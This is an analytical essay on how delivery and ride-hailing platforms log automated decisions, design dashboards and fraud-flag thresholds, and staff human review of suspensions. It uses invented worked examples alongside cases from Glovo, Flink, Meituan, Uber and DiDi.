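The one-star rating enters the courier's average, which changes the score. The score triggers the flag and, on Monday, determines when the courier can book shifts. On Saturday, a reviewer can trace the flag back to the rating. After removing the rating, staff can trace its effects forward to find everything else that needs correcting. Otherwise, they might cancel the suspension but leave the courier among the last to book shifts on Monday.

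Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture such data. Programmers can specify what each application should save, which keeps the log small but misses anything they did not anticipate, such as a handover time. Or the infrastructure can record all data that passes between programs, which misses less but produces huge, complicated logs. Neither method would catch a phone call between a dispatcher and a courier, so people also have to enter some facts by hand. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds that useful context can include the state of the workflow, which in this case could mean whether the courier's account was already under review on Friday.

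### Stale data and unrecorded overrides

A complete log can still reproduce a mistake. Suppose that courier B's 11 minutes came from a location that was four minutes old, and that B had since ridden away and was now 15 minutes from the restaurant. With current data, courier A would have been chosen even with the penalty, with 13 to C's 14. Replaying the stored values would select B again, so the reviewer would need to see the age of the location to suspect an error.

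Some data becomes outdated over weeks. DiDi groups drivers by past behaviour and prepares a profile of each group in advance. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that if a profile marks a group as likely to cancel trips with long pickups, the system may avoid giving those drivers such trips, which could reduce their earnings. A driver who has stopped cancelling could keep losing trips until the company updates the groups, so the log should include the profile's date as well as its content. Catching old data before it does harm would be even better, and Singh and colleagues suggest that software could use provenance records to filter out data past an expiry date.

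Logs can easily miss overrides because they often happen outside the main system. A dispatcher might phone courier A and give them an order that the log still assigns to courier B. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs", since daily work tends to drift from written procedures. A log may also record an override without its real reason, as in the file of the Foodinho courier who had died, where the reason given was "other".

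Missing overrides also distort the statistics. Suppose reviewers reverse 20 out of 100 suspensions, but the log records only 5 of the reversals. The software will seem to have been right 95 times instead of 80. If the platform uses the log to train a model, the model would also learn from the results of a dispatcher's choice as though the software had made it.

### Altered records

Who is liable for a mistake can depend on the log, which gives people a reason to change it. Companies also have a reason to keep a good log, since the same entries may show that they were not liable.

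Even an honest correction can destroy evidence if it overwrites the original entry. If a reviewer restores the late courier's score by typing 4.08 over 3.95, anyone who opens the file later will see a flag on a courier whose score appears to have been above the threshold. The reviewer should add a new entry with a name, a time and a reason, and leave the old one unchanged.

One common way to make secret changes to a log harder is to give each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes a recorded rating, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so it should regularly deposit a recent one with someone outside the company.

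This method only detects changes made after the deposit. If the restaurant falsely records a handover at 19:16, the fingerprint will still match the log. Comparing the recorded time with another source, such as the location of the courier's phone, would be more useful for detecting the false entry.

### Explanations written afterwards

Suppose courier A asks why the 18:42 order went to courier B. A support tool that sees only the result might wrongly reply that B was closer. With the full log, an agent can check this explanation before sending it and see that A was 9 minutes away while B was 11. The agent can also check that removing the penalty changes the result, which means the penalty does explain it.

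Explanations of machine learning are harder to check. In DiDi's system, a large language model writes a description of each group of drivers. The system turns the description into a list of numbers, which the prediction model uses. Lyu and colleagues present the descriptions as an advantage because staff can read them and look for bias.

Staff can spot an objectionable sentence that way. But the prediction model uses only the numbers, so a sentence about cancelling long pickups does not show how much the description reduced a driver's chance of getting a particular trip. DiDi could estimate this by running the prediction again with a different description. The language model also writes simple yes-or-no rules for each group, but according to the paper, these are not identical to what the prediction model receives. Giving a worker one of these rules as the reason for a lost trip could mislead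 them, even if the rule described the group fairly well.

Platforms should therefore store the actual parts of the score when the software makes the decision. They can still generate a readable explanation later if they label it as generated afterwards and check it against the stored numbers.

### Standards for logs

Two draft technical standards may eventually make logs more consistent. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European one the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment.

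A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the European draft, *prEN 18229-1*. Its catalogue entry lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the organisations meet that date, platforms will have the standard about six months before the AI Act's postponed logging duties begin.

CEN/CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* is "not specific to any particular sector", according to its abstract. A general standard can specify that companies record inputs and versions, but it is unlikely to mention acceptance penalties or the time when a restaurant hands over a meal. Platforms will have to work out such details themselves, preferably with couriers, who know what goes wrong when they pick up orders.

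### How long to keep the records

Keeping logs for longer helps workers who are slow to notice that they are gradually getting fewer good offers. It also helps reveal a penalty that falls mainly on one group of workers, which may only become visible across thousands of decisions. Platforms need to keep old models and settings too, because otherwise a reviewer in September would replay a decision from March with the newer software.

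Storing logs costs money, and at DoorDash's estimated rate for full use, six months of training entries would come to about 32 billion. Surveillance is the more serious objection, because a detailed assignment log can reveal where each courier was throughout the day, when they took breaks and which jobs they refused. Somebody with access could use it to find out who attended a protest. Cobbe and colleagues warn of such privacy risks, and add that people can struggle to find what they need in a log that contains everything.

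A platform can reduce the risk by keeping the values the software used and deleting the raw data earlier. To replay the 18:42 decision, a reviewer needs the times of 9, 11 and 14 minutes and the penalty, but not the couriers' coordinates. Once the coordinates are deleted, though, nobody can check whether courier B was really 11 minutes away. Keeping coordinates for a few weeks and the decision record for much longer seems a reasonable compromise, since a courier who objects to a single assignment will often do so quickly.

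Singh and his co-authors suggest summarising or compressing old records. Summaries can still reveal broad patterns, but they are useless to a courier with a complaint about one evening. Random samples have the same weakness, because a 1% sample has only a one in a hundred chance of including any given decision. Whichever method platforms use, they should keep the file on a challenged decision until the dispute is over.

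Decision logs can also reveal how reviewers work. A record of which documents a reviewer opened, and for how long, helps establish whether anyone really examined the case. But a manager could use the same record to rank reviewers by speed, and reviewers who expect this might hurry or click through documents without reading them. It seems justified to store the evidence reviewers opened, their decisions and their reasons, but not every mouse movement.

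The platform should also log who looks at the log. An agent who searches a courier's movements without an open case would then leave a record.

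## What dashboards show and which cases they flag

Nobody can read a log that grows by a million entries a day, so dashboards reduce it to a live map of the work, a queue of flagged accounts, a file on each worker and charts of trends. These screens largely determine what staff notice and what they can do about it.

Platforms rarely publish their internal screens. Apart from the Italian inspection of Glovo, the most detailed descriptions come from a parcel company, a grocery delivery company and a small American platform.

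### The live map

Glovo's map showed where couriers were and let staff block an account. JD Logistics, a Chinese parcel company, puts the parcels on the map instead, according to *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time in Mixed Imbalanced Delivery and Pickup* (2025). Station managers in Beijing see a blue marker for each pickup and a green one for each delivery. Clicking a marker shows the courier, the address, the promised time and a machine-learning model's estimate of when the courier will finish. A panel beside the map summarises one courier's day, including the share of parcels on time and those about to run late.

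Before a parcel is late, managers can phone the courier, send extra crowdsourced workers to help, or move pickups from couriers with poor predicted performance to others with better predictions. The customer benefits from any of these, but the courier may gain a helper or lose work, depending on which the manager chooses.

The predicted time looks more precise than it is. On test data from Beijing, the model's root mean square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 14.7 minutes. A parcel shown as five minutes late could easily arrive on time, and the information the paper lists for each parcel includes no margin of error. The model's inputs also include the courier's age, gender and length of employment. These could influence who loses pickups, but a manager who sees only a predicted time cannot tell whether they do.

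A map, like the late courier's log, can leave out the cause of a delay. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery in China, describes customers who treat locations and routes as evidence of a courier's behaviour, and couriers who change their routes to look reasonable on the customer's map. Operators could misread a map in the same way.

Nosh, a small food delivery platform in Colorado, had much cruder screens. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (Dalal, Chiem and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people connected with the platform, including restaurant owners, couriers and dispatch staff. Staff typically used four programs at once, among them one for shifts, one for customers' requests and one for arranging refunds. One dispatcher described the job as "to skim and identify issues".

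Nosh's dispatchers could still do a lot. In one case, a courier was already carrying one order when a second restaurant forgot to start the timer that told couriers when food would be ready. Because the timer wasn't running, a dispatcher learned the cause of the delay from the courier. The dispatcher then changed the route by hand so that the first meal would not get cold, and the courier received no penalty for leaving the second order behind.

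*Algorithm Collaboration* (Shu, 2024) found that Chinese food delivery stations also combine automatic dispatch with human intervention. The intervention doesn't always help couriers. The Chinese magazine Renwu investigated the industry in 2020, and the collective Chuang (2020) translated its report. According to Chuang's summary, a supervisor at the delivery platform Ele.me admitted that staff intervened to make conditions harder for riders.

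Some screens exist only as designs or prototypes. *OpenCourier* (2025) proposes software for community-owned delivery platforms. Administrators could monitor each task's status, choose the rule that matches tasks with couriers, or assign a task to a particular courier. The developers had built these functions but not yet tested them with working couriers.

### The queue and the case file

Flink is a grocery delivery company that employs its riders. Its guide for managers, *Hub Portal*, describes a list of employees that managers can sort with a filter called "Termination eligibility", which puts the most critical cases first. The list shows each person's missed shifts, late arrivals, share of accepted trips, latest feedback and "performance group".

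The software puts workers in one of four performance groups each week by comparing them with the average at their local warehouse. Top performers are above average on every relevant measure and have missed no shifts. The worst performers are below average on most measures or have missed a shift without a valid reason, so one such absence can put the fastest rider in the bottom group.

Comparing people with an average also guarantees that some will look bad. Suppose only two unrelated measures count, the share of accepted trips and deliveries per hour, and half the riders are below average on each. A quarter of the riders would then be below average on both. If everyone became 20% faster, the same people would still be at the bottom. To judge whether a rider works well enough, a manager also needs a fixed standard.

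Clicking on a rider's name opens their employee file, which contains their status, contact details and past feedback. From there, the manager can take the rider offline or block the account. To add feedback, the manager picks a measure and a date and writes a comment. The form has no separate field for the rider's reply, although the manager could type it into the comment.

Blocking and unblocking are blunt controls. In the invented case of the late courier, a reviewer with only these two buttons could keep the account open but could not remove the one-star rating or restore the score. A better case file would let the reviewer exclude a rating, correct the recorded cause of a delay, ask the courier a question and see how each change would affect the score.

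Some of Flink's controls take effect before a manager is involved. If a rider declines two offers, or lets two in a row expire, the software takes them offline until they ask a shift leader to put them back. The guide describes this as a chance to discuss why the rider declined. If courts interpret "restrict" broadly in Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a person might have to make the decision to take a rider offline.

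The definitions behind the figures also matter. Flink counts the time a rider spends without an assigned bike as "unaccounted", along with extra breaks and time logged out, so a shortage of working bikes could look like riders wasting time. But the warehouse's acceptance rate leaves out offers that a manager withdrew by hand, so the company can allow for outside causes when it chooses to.

### How a threshold turns a score into a flag

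The threshold that triggers a flag or a penalty can change while the work stays the same. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the platform's maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery fell from one hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. A 40-minute delivery over that distance would have been on time in 2017 but late in 2018. Anyone reviewing a rise in late deliveries needs to know when the limit changed.

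The Aapti Institute and GIZ report that low speed or accuracy in online data work can lead to a warning or removal. Accuracy is harder to measure than speed because someone has to know the right answer. One way to measure it is to mix in test tasks that the company has already solved.

Suppose a company gives each worker 20 test tasks and flags anyone who gets fewer than 18 right. A good worker, who is right 95% of the time, has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. A worker who is right only 85% of the time has a 40% chance of not being flagged. With 100 test tasks and the same pass mark of 90%, these chances fall to about 1% and 10%.

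More evidence reduces both kinds of mistake, but it takes time to gather and won't help if the company's own answers are wrong. Moving the pass mark takes no extra time, but it reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

### A week with 2,440 flags

The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms gets worse when the platform is looking for something rare. In an invented example, software checks 100,000 accounts for fraud in one week, and 500 of them are fraudulent. It catches 450 of those (90%) but also wrongly flags 1,990 of the 99,500 honest accounts (2%). Only 450 of the 2,440 flags, or 18%, are correct.

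The platform can change these results by raising or lowering the fraud score at which the software flags an account. The middle row shows the week just described, and the figures in all three rows are invented.

| Fraud score needed for a flag | Fraudulent accounts caught | Fraudulent accounts missed | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 | 150 | 398 | 47% |
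| **Medium** | **450** | **50** | **1,990** | **18%** |
| Low | 490 | 10 | 5,970 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 100 more fraudulent accounts and flags 1,592 more honest ones, or about 16 honest accounts for each additional fraudulent one. Lowering it again to low catches another 40 fraudulent accounts and flags another 3,980 honest ones, or about 100 for each.

Sixteen may be acceptable if a flag means that a reviewer spends a few minutes checking documents while the worker keeps working. But if the flag suspends the account at once, 1,990 honest people lose access to their work in a week. A platform that uses the same flags for both purposes probably needs two thresholds, with a much higher one for anything that stops someone from working.

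The share of correct flags also depends on how common fraud is. If 5,000 of the 100,000 accounts were fraudulent, the same software would produce 4,500 correct flags and 1,900 wrong ones, so 70% would be right. Software tested on data with a lot of fraud can therefore look far better than it will in ordinary use. A dashboard should show how many of last week's flags turned out to be right, because a manager can't work this out from knowing that the software clears 98% of honest workers.

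If the software checked every account weekly, with a 2% risk of falsely flagging an honest worker each time, 65% of honest workers would get at least one false flag in a year, assuming each result was independent. The results are unlikely to be independent, because someone who works unusual hours or shares an address with other couriers may trigger the same rule repeatedly, while most colleagues never do. A case file should show earlier flags that reviewers dismissed, so that the next reviewer doesn't mistake a repeated error for a pattern of suspicious behaviour.

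Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers see all 2,440 flagged accounts, but the 50 fraudulent accounts that the system missed are among the 97,560 without a flag. If staff checked 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 60% chance of finding no fraud. A platform that reports no missed fraud may not have checked enough accounts to find any.

### Charts that show when errors increase

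The queue shows problems with individual accounts. Trend charts can reveal problems with the rules or the software, such as an update that makes all assignments slightly worse. These charts usually have no controls, so whoever watches them needs the authority to change a setting or restore the previous version.

Few platforms seem to have ideal charts. Nosh had the data, but its software could not produce reports, so staff compiled them by hand. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) describes a research simulator for deliveries by riders and drones. Its screen plots a new algorithm's results over stored results from older algorithms for the same times of day. Operators could use a similar chart after changing a rule, if they also had a measure of harm to workers.

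An error rate goes up and down by chance, so staff need a way to tell random variation from a real change. A control chart plots the rate over time and adds a limit that the rate would rarely exceed by chance alone.

Suppose that reviewers recheck 200 random decisions every day and normally find that 2%, or four, are wrong. The standard deviation measures how much this rate typically varies from day to day:

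√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0099, or about one percentage point

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate. Here that is just under 5%, so the chart flags any day with ten or more errors.

Now suppose the true error rate rises to 3%. The average day has six errors, and only about 8% of days have ten or more. The chart will therefore take about 12 days on average to give a signal. If the platform makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will have made about 1,200 extra wrong decisions by then.

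A lower limit would reveal the change sooner. At two standard deviations, eight errors are enough to trigger an alarm, and the average wait falls to about four days. But false alarms would then occur about every 20 days instead of every 134. Rechecking 800 decisions a day would cut the wait to just over four days without more false alarms, but it would take four times the work. A chart that adds up small excesses from day to day can also show a lasting increase somewhat sooner.

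All of these figures depend on reviewers recognising wrong decisions. If a restaurant's delay made a courier late but the log doesn't record the delay, reviewers will count the courier's penalty as correct, and the error won't appear on the chart.

### Harm that averages hide

A city-wide error rate can look normal while one district has a serious problem. Suppose a faulty map update sends couriers in one district to a closed bridge. The district accounts for 5% of the platform's decisions, and its error rate jumps from 2% to 10%. The city-wide rate rises only to 2.4%, and the three-sigma chart would take about 42 days on average to signal.

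If reviewers instead rechecked 50 decisions a day from that district alone, its chart would usually give a signal on the first or second day. But the platform doesn't know in advance which district will have the problem, so with 20 districts, reviewers would have to recheck 1,000 decisions a day. Even if nothing had changed, at least one of the 20 charts would give a false alarm on about three days out of ten. Reviewers could do fewer rechecks by sampling most districts lightly and taking a larger sample wherever couriers complain or a rule has just changed.

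The harm can also fall disproportionately on one group of workers. Suppose that, in the week with 2,440 flags, 10,000 of the honest workers had recently changed phones and the software wrongly flagged 1,000 of them, leaving 990 wrong flags among the other 89,500. Honest workers with new phones would have a 10% risk of being wrongly flagged, compared with 1.1% for other honest workers, but the dashboard would still show the same average of 2%. If recent migrants change phones more often than others, the software could disadvantage them without using any data on nationality.

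Staff can find such differences only if the dashboard lets them split the figures by area, time of day, vehicle and other relevant circumstances. A high error rate in a small group proves very little, since one wrong suspension among five couriers gives a rate of 20%, but the file is still worth checking.

### When there are too many alarms

People who receive many false alarms tend to pay less attention to later alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the invented week, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 82% of the time but would let all 450 fraudulent accounts through. Reviewers can also trust the software too much, so a manager who sees that a flag was quickly dismissed or accepted learns little about whether anyone examined the case.

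Alarm fatigue also affects honest workers. If most fraud flags turn out to be wrong, reviewers may start to skim every case, including those where a courier has sent evidence. Wrong flags also lengthen the queue, so flagged workers wait longer for a decision.

One remedy is to combine alarms that have the same cause. Suppose a slow kitchen delays 12 orders and the software flags 12 couriers for poor performance. The reviewer would have to open 12 files and might not notice until the third or fourth that the same restaurant keeps appearing. A single alarm about the restaurant would take less time to handle, and it would protect all 12 couriers if the platform excluded the ratings for those orders.

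Alarms also work better when staff know what to do about them. When too few people are packing orders at a Flink warehouse, the screen shows the warning "Picking bottleneck", and under the guide managers should ask available riders to help. The label "Worst performer" comes with no such guidance. The manager still has to find out whether the rider was ill, had a broken bike or was simply slow.

Platforms can also withdraw flags that no longer matter, such as one about an expired document after the courier has uploaded a new one. Hiding alarms just because reviewers usually dismiss them is riskier. Tired reviewers may have dismissed the alarms without reading them, and the platform would then be treating those dismissals as evidence that nothing was wrong.

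### Choosing what to measure

Many of the figures in these examples measure speed and customer satisfaction. *Gendered Organisation of Platform Food Delivery Work in China* (Zhang and Chan, 2025) describes a morning roll call at which a Meituan supervisor reported the rate of late deliveries and the number of bad reviews. Renwu's investigation found that delivery time was the most important measure in the platforms' systems.

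JD Logistics also judged its dashboard by punctuality. Before the company introduced it at more than 70 stations, on-time rates there were similar to those at about 300 other stations. Afterwards, they were 0.68 percentage points higher. *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time in Mixed Imbalanced Delivery and Pickup* estimates that the system could save more than 270,000 yuan (about $38,000) a day if all 200,000 of the company's couriers used it. The paper gives no figures for changes in the pay or working hours of couriers who lost pickups.

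*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) distinguishes between using data to fix problems in a process, such as recurring bottlenecks, and using it to get more work out of people. The German logistics company in the study recorded workers' movements to improve its processes. Its managers did not set out to build a surveillance system, but knowledge about the work became more centralised and workers lost power. A dashboard intended to improve processes can therefore still weaken the position of the workers it measures.

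A platform that wants to protect workers has to measure wrongful penalties directly, because many people don't complain. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 workers in a month, 50 complain and 20 get their accounts back. A dashboard that counts only successful complaints might show an error rate of 2%. If reviewers then recheck a random sample of 100 suspensions and find that 8 were wrong, the real number of wrongful suspensions is probably closer to 80. About 60 of those workers would not have got their accounts back.

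A sample of 100 gives a rough estimate, and the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 150. Even the lower figure is twice what the complaints suggest. The platform could show this estimate next to the on-time rate, together with the income the workers lost. A manager who shortens a delivery limit would then see how many minutes the change saved customers and how many couriers were penalised for delays they did not cause.

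## Whether a person can act in time

A reviewer can reach the right decision and still be too late. The correction has to take effect after an automated decision but before the first harm that is hard to undo, such as a worker losing a shift to someone else or being unable to pay rent while suspended. In that time, someone has to detect the problem, the case has to wait for a reviewer, and the reviewer has to read it, decide, and put the change into effect.

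For the late courier, the interval lasts 68 hours and 10 minutes, from Friday at 19:50, when the score fell, to Monday at 16:00, when booking opens. In the table, which continues this invented example, the reviewer asks the restaurant when it handed over the food.

| Step | What happens | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software flags the account on Saturday at 08:00 | 12 h 10 min |
| Waiting | Reviewer opens the case at 09:10 | 1 h 10 min |
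| Reading | Reviewer notices the missing 18 minutes | 10 min |
| Deciding | Restaurant replies on Sunday at 09:20 and the reviewer removes the rating | 24 h |
| Putting into effect | The team that maintains the scores enters the correction on Monday at 09:00 | 23 h 40 min |
| **Total** | | **61 h 10 min** |

The correction arrived seven hours before booking opened. Reading took ten minutes, so a faster reader would have made almost no difference. Storing the handover time in the log would have saved a day.

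Platforms can also lengthen the time a person has to act. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a slide presentation, describes a seven-day delay before riders' ratings enter the calculation. Uber gives privacy and security as its reasons, but such a delay also gives staff a week to exclude an unfair rating before anyone loses work because of it.

### Why people cannot approve every assignment

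The Chinese delivery platform Meituan handled 150 million orders for food and retail goods on one Saturday in July 2025, according to China Daily. This was a record, although *When Data Becomes Judgment* gives the same figure as the platform's daily volume that month. Suppose that a person spent 30 seconds checking the assignment of each order:

150,000,000 orders ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,740 orders a second

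1,740 × 30 seconds ≈ 52,000 people checking at every moment

Someone who works 37.5 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so Meituan would need about 233,000 employees for this task. Even that many could not keep up at dinner time. KrASIA's *Meituan hits 120 million orders in a day* (2025) reports that on 5 July customers placed more than 20 million of the day's 120 million orders in two evening hours. Checking those would have taken over 83,000 people working at once.

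Customers might tolerate the extra half-minute, since the average delivery on the record day took 34 minutes, but the check would be of little use. Dispatch software weighs many orders and couriers against each other. A person who sees one pairing for 30 seconds can't tell whether a better one existed, so most checkers would probably just approve the one they were shown.

### Limits, samples, pauses and fallbacks

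People can still set limits in advance. They might cap the distance to a restaurant, or forbid the software to penalise couriers who refuse orders from a kitchen with long waits. They can also limit how many accounts a rule may suspend in an hour. The invented week of 2,440 fraud flags averages between 14 and 15 flags an hour. With a limit of 40 an hour, a faulty update that flagged 500 accounts at once would suspend 40 people, and the other 460 could keep working while they waited for a reviewer. The same limit would apply during a real wave of fraud, so someone who can raise it has to be on duty.

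Meituan's servers had a limit of this general kind. Yicai's *Meituan Has Record Transactions, App Briefly Crashes* reports that the surge on 5 July triggered traffic controls around 18:00, which disrupted service in some regions until later that evening. Nobody had to approve the controls first, which is the advantage of a preset limit. Although the controls protected the servers, couriers in those regions may well have lost deliveries.

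Sampling works more slowly, because staff may need many days of rechecks to notice a higher error rate. By then, the affected workers have already lost the jobs, so sampling mainly protects workers whom the same errors would have harmed later.

Once staff know a rule is faulty, they can pause it. In the example of the three couriers, they could switch off the four-minute penalty for low acceptance rates and leave the rest of the dispatch software running. If they don't know which part is faulty, they need a simpler replacement, such as offering each order to the nearest free courier. That method would probably send couriers to restaurants too early, because it ignores cooking times, but people can understand and check it.

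Assigning orders by hand is realistic only for a small platform, or perhaps for a single district of a large one. If a dispatcher needs a minute per order, 3,000 orders an hour would take 50 dispatchers. No large platform seems to have published its procedure for pausing a dispatch rule, so it is hard to know whether a manager on a Saturday evening has the authority to pause one, or whether anyone has recently tried switching to manual assignment.

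### How many reviewers suspensions need

Suspensions are rare enough for people to examine every one. At 10 minutes each, the 2,440 weekly flags take about 407 hours to review. A reviewer who works 37.5 hours a week can handle 225 flags, so ten reviewers can handle 2,250 and fall 190 further behind each week.

A shortage like this can go unnoticed for months. New cases would wait less than two weeks until about week 24. If the cases were workers' requests for review, the platform could meet the Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline until then, even though the queue grew every week. The Directive requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" for oversight, but it doesn't specify a number of staff or a maximum queue.

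Eleven reviewers can keep up on average, but cases still have to wait when several arrive together. The usual way to estimate this wait is the Erlang C formula, which telephone companies used to decide how many operators they needed:

W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

W is the average wait in hours, c the number of reviewers, μ the cases each can finish in an hour and λ the number of new flags an hour. P is the probability that a new flag finds every reviewer busy. With a = λ ÷ μ, it is:

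P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

λ is 2,440 ÷ 37.5, or about 65.1 an hour, μ is 6 an hour, and a is λ ÷ μ, or about 10.8. With eleven reviewers (c = 11), P is 0.95 and cμ − λ is 0.93, so the wait is 0.95 ÷ 0.93, or about an hour.

| Reviewers | Share of time spent on cases | Average wait in staffed time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Grows every week |
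| 11 | 99% | About 1 hour |
| 12 | 90% | About 6 minutes |
| 13 | 83% | About 2 minutes |

The formula assumes that flags arrive independently, at a steady average rate, and only while reviewers are at work. It also assumes that review times average 10 minutes but vary widely, following an exponential distribution, and that reviewers take the oldest case first and do no other work that week.

If meetings, training and sick days took up 15% of thirteen reviewers' hours, they would be about as stretched as the eleven in the table. Small changes in review time matter just as much. If the average review took 11 minutes instead of 10, eleven reviewers would fall behind by 190 cases a week, as ten do now. At nine minutes, ten reviewers could just keep up, so a manager who can't hire anyone has an obvious reason to ask for quicker reviews.

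### Nights, weekends and bursts

The assumption about staffed time shortens the calculated waits the most. If all thirteen reviewers work from 09:00 to 16:30, Monday to Friday, and flags arrive evenly around the clock, about 940 flags pile up by Monday morning. The team doesn't clear this backlog until late on Wednesday afternoon, and the average wait over the week is about 25 hours instead of two minutes.

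Fourteen reviewers working in shifts, with three always on duty, would cut the average wait to about 11 minutes. Adding one person therefore helps far less than moving the others to nights and weekends. In practice, a platform would schedule more reviewers in the evening, when most people order food.

A sudden rise in flags takes much longer to clear when reviewers have little spare capacity. If a faulty update adds 500 flags, thirteen reviewers with spare capacity for about 13 cases an hour can clear them in just over a working week. Eleven reviewers have spare capacity for less than one case an hour, so they would need more than 14 weeks. Pausing the rule and closing its flags in bulk would be much faster, if staff can identify which flags it produced.

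### Suspending first or reviewing first

While a flagged account awaits review, the platform must either suspend it or leave it open. Of the 2,440 flagged accounts, 450 are fraudulent and 1,990 are honest. For each day of waiting, honest workers lose 1,990 days of access if the accounts are suspended, and fraudsters gain 450 days if they are left open. Suspending the accounts therefore does less harm only if a day of fraud on one account does more than 4.4 times as much damage as an honest worker's lost day.

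If an honest worker loses €80 a day (an invented figure), fraud would have to cost more than about €354 per account per day. This depends heavily on how high a fraud score the software requires before it flags an account:

| Fraud score needed for a flag | Honest workers suspended per fraudulent account | Daily cost of fraud at which suspending first breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.1 | €91 |
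| **Medium** | **4.4** | **€354** |
| Low | 12.2 | €975 |

Even the medium row makes suspending everyone look better than it is. Accounts that score between the medium and high thresholds include about 16 honest workers for each fraudster, so their break-even point is over €1,270 a day. This supports requiring a higher score for a suspension than for a flag.

The length of the wait determines how much harm either choice does, though it doesn't affect the break-even point. If the platform suspended first, the honest workers would lose about 2,100 days of access in total with thirteen reviewers working office hours. With fourteen working in shifts, they would lose about 30, and the choice would matter much less. Both totals apply only if the file contains everything the reviewer needs. If the reviewer has to ask the worker for a document and wait six days for it, as Glovo's procedure allowed,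 the honest workers lose almost 12,000 days.

Counting days also treats every day as equally harmful, but the harm can come early or late. A fraudster may take most of the money in the first hour. A worker may get through one day without income but lose the car after a month, and without a car, reopening the account doesn't get them back to work. *Fired by An App* (2023), a report by the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United, uses a survey of 810 California drivers that the group ran with a civil rights organisation. Of those who had lost access to an account, temporarily or permanently, 18% reported losing their car and 12% their home. Drivers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are probably too high for drivers in general.

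The platform usually bears some of the cost of fraud, but the worker pays for a wrongful suspension. If each earns €80 a day, the 1,990 honest workers together lose about €159,000 by waiting one day. If the platform had to repay that, hiring two more reviewers would seem inexpensive by comparison.

### When an immediate block is defensible

The case for blocking a worker immediately is strongest when someone could be seriously hurt within hours and the evidence concerns that particular worker. If a passenger reports an assault, for example, few people would want the driver to keep collecting passengers until someone can review the report on Monday morning. A low score or a late delivery doesn't justify an immediate block, because a few more days of ordinary work do little harm.

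Some of these blocks will still be wrong. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) warns drivers that a smell of alcohol or drugs left by a rider can be mistaken for a sign of impairment, and that the law can require a temporary hold during the investigation. One Californian driver told Rideshare Drivers United about losing access for 36 hours after an impairment complaint from a passenger who was angry about where he had been dropped off.

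Fraud is harder to classify. Seattle's deactivation rules count it as "egregious misconduct", for which a company can block an account without advance notice, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025). The Australian Transport Workers' Union's *FAQ unfair deactivation protections* (2025) also lists fraud, along with theft and assault, among the reasons for deactivation without a warning. But in the invented week, 82% of the fraud flags were wrong. The exception is meant for people who have committed fraud, and it does a lot of damage if a platform applies it to everyone its software suspects.

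Platforms can often take a narrower measure than a full block. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (2026) gives the example of a driver who, after a problem with an alcohol delivery, might lose alcohol orders but keep food deliveries and rides. If a platform suspects payment fraud, it could briefly withhold the disputed payment and let the person continue working.

Any immediate block should go to the front of the review queue and end automatically after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer extends it. Otherwise a worker can stay blocked simply because nobody has read the file. In EU countries that have adopted the Directive's rules, a person must decide even on a temporary suspension, so a platform that wants to block accounts at night needs someone on duty to make that decision.

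Uber said in 2023 that it banned nobody over a safety report without a human review, but that drivers could lose access during an investigation. By that account, a person reviewed each case before a permanent ban, though possibly after the driver's income had stopped. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 350 deactivated New York drivers, most of whom reported receiving no prior notice. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected the answers, and a rival drivers' organisation, the Independent Drivers Guild, dismissed the data as erroneous (Work-Bites, *NYC App-Based Drivers*).

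### Published waiting times

Platforms publish appeal deadlines more readily than data on results. In Colorado, Uber promises a final answer within 14 days of an appeal unless circumstances outside its control require more time. In April 2026, it said it would keep reducing review times but did not give a current average. The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025) reports that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash did not provide their deactivation rates.

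Individual cases vary widely. Another driver in the Californian survey lost access for 10 days. According to *Application by the Applicant* (2026), FairWorkMate's summary of an Australian case, a DiDi driver reported an incident of 8 January 2026, lost access temporarily, and then lost it permanently on 27 January. Australia's employment tribunal later found the deactivation unfair and ordered DiDi to restore his account. Nobody can calculate a typical wait from such cases, because the worst ones are the most likely to reach a tribunal or a newspaper.

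A platform that measures only the time to its first answer could also count an appeal as a success when the worker waits months to get her account back. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports the case of a Chicago-area driver whose temporary licence Uber had mistaken for a fake. She was told to expect an answer to her appeal in 24 to 72 hours. Uber rejected the appeal. It reopened her account about three months after she lost access, within days of questions from a television station, and paid her an estimate of her lost earnings.

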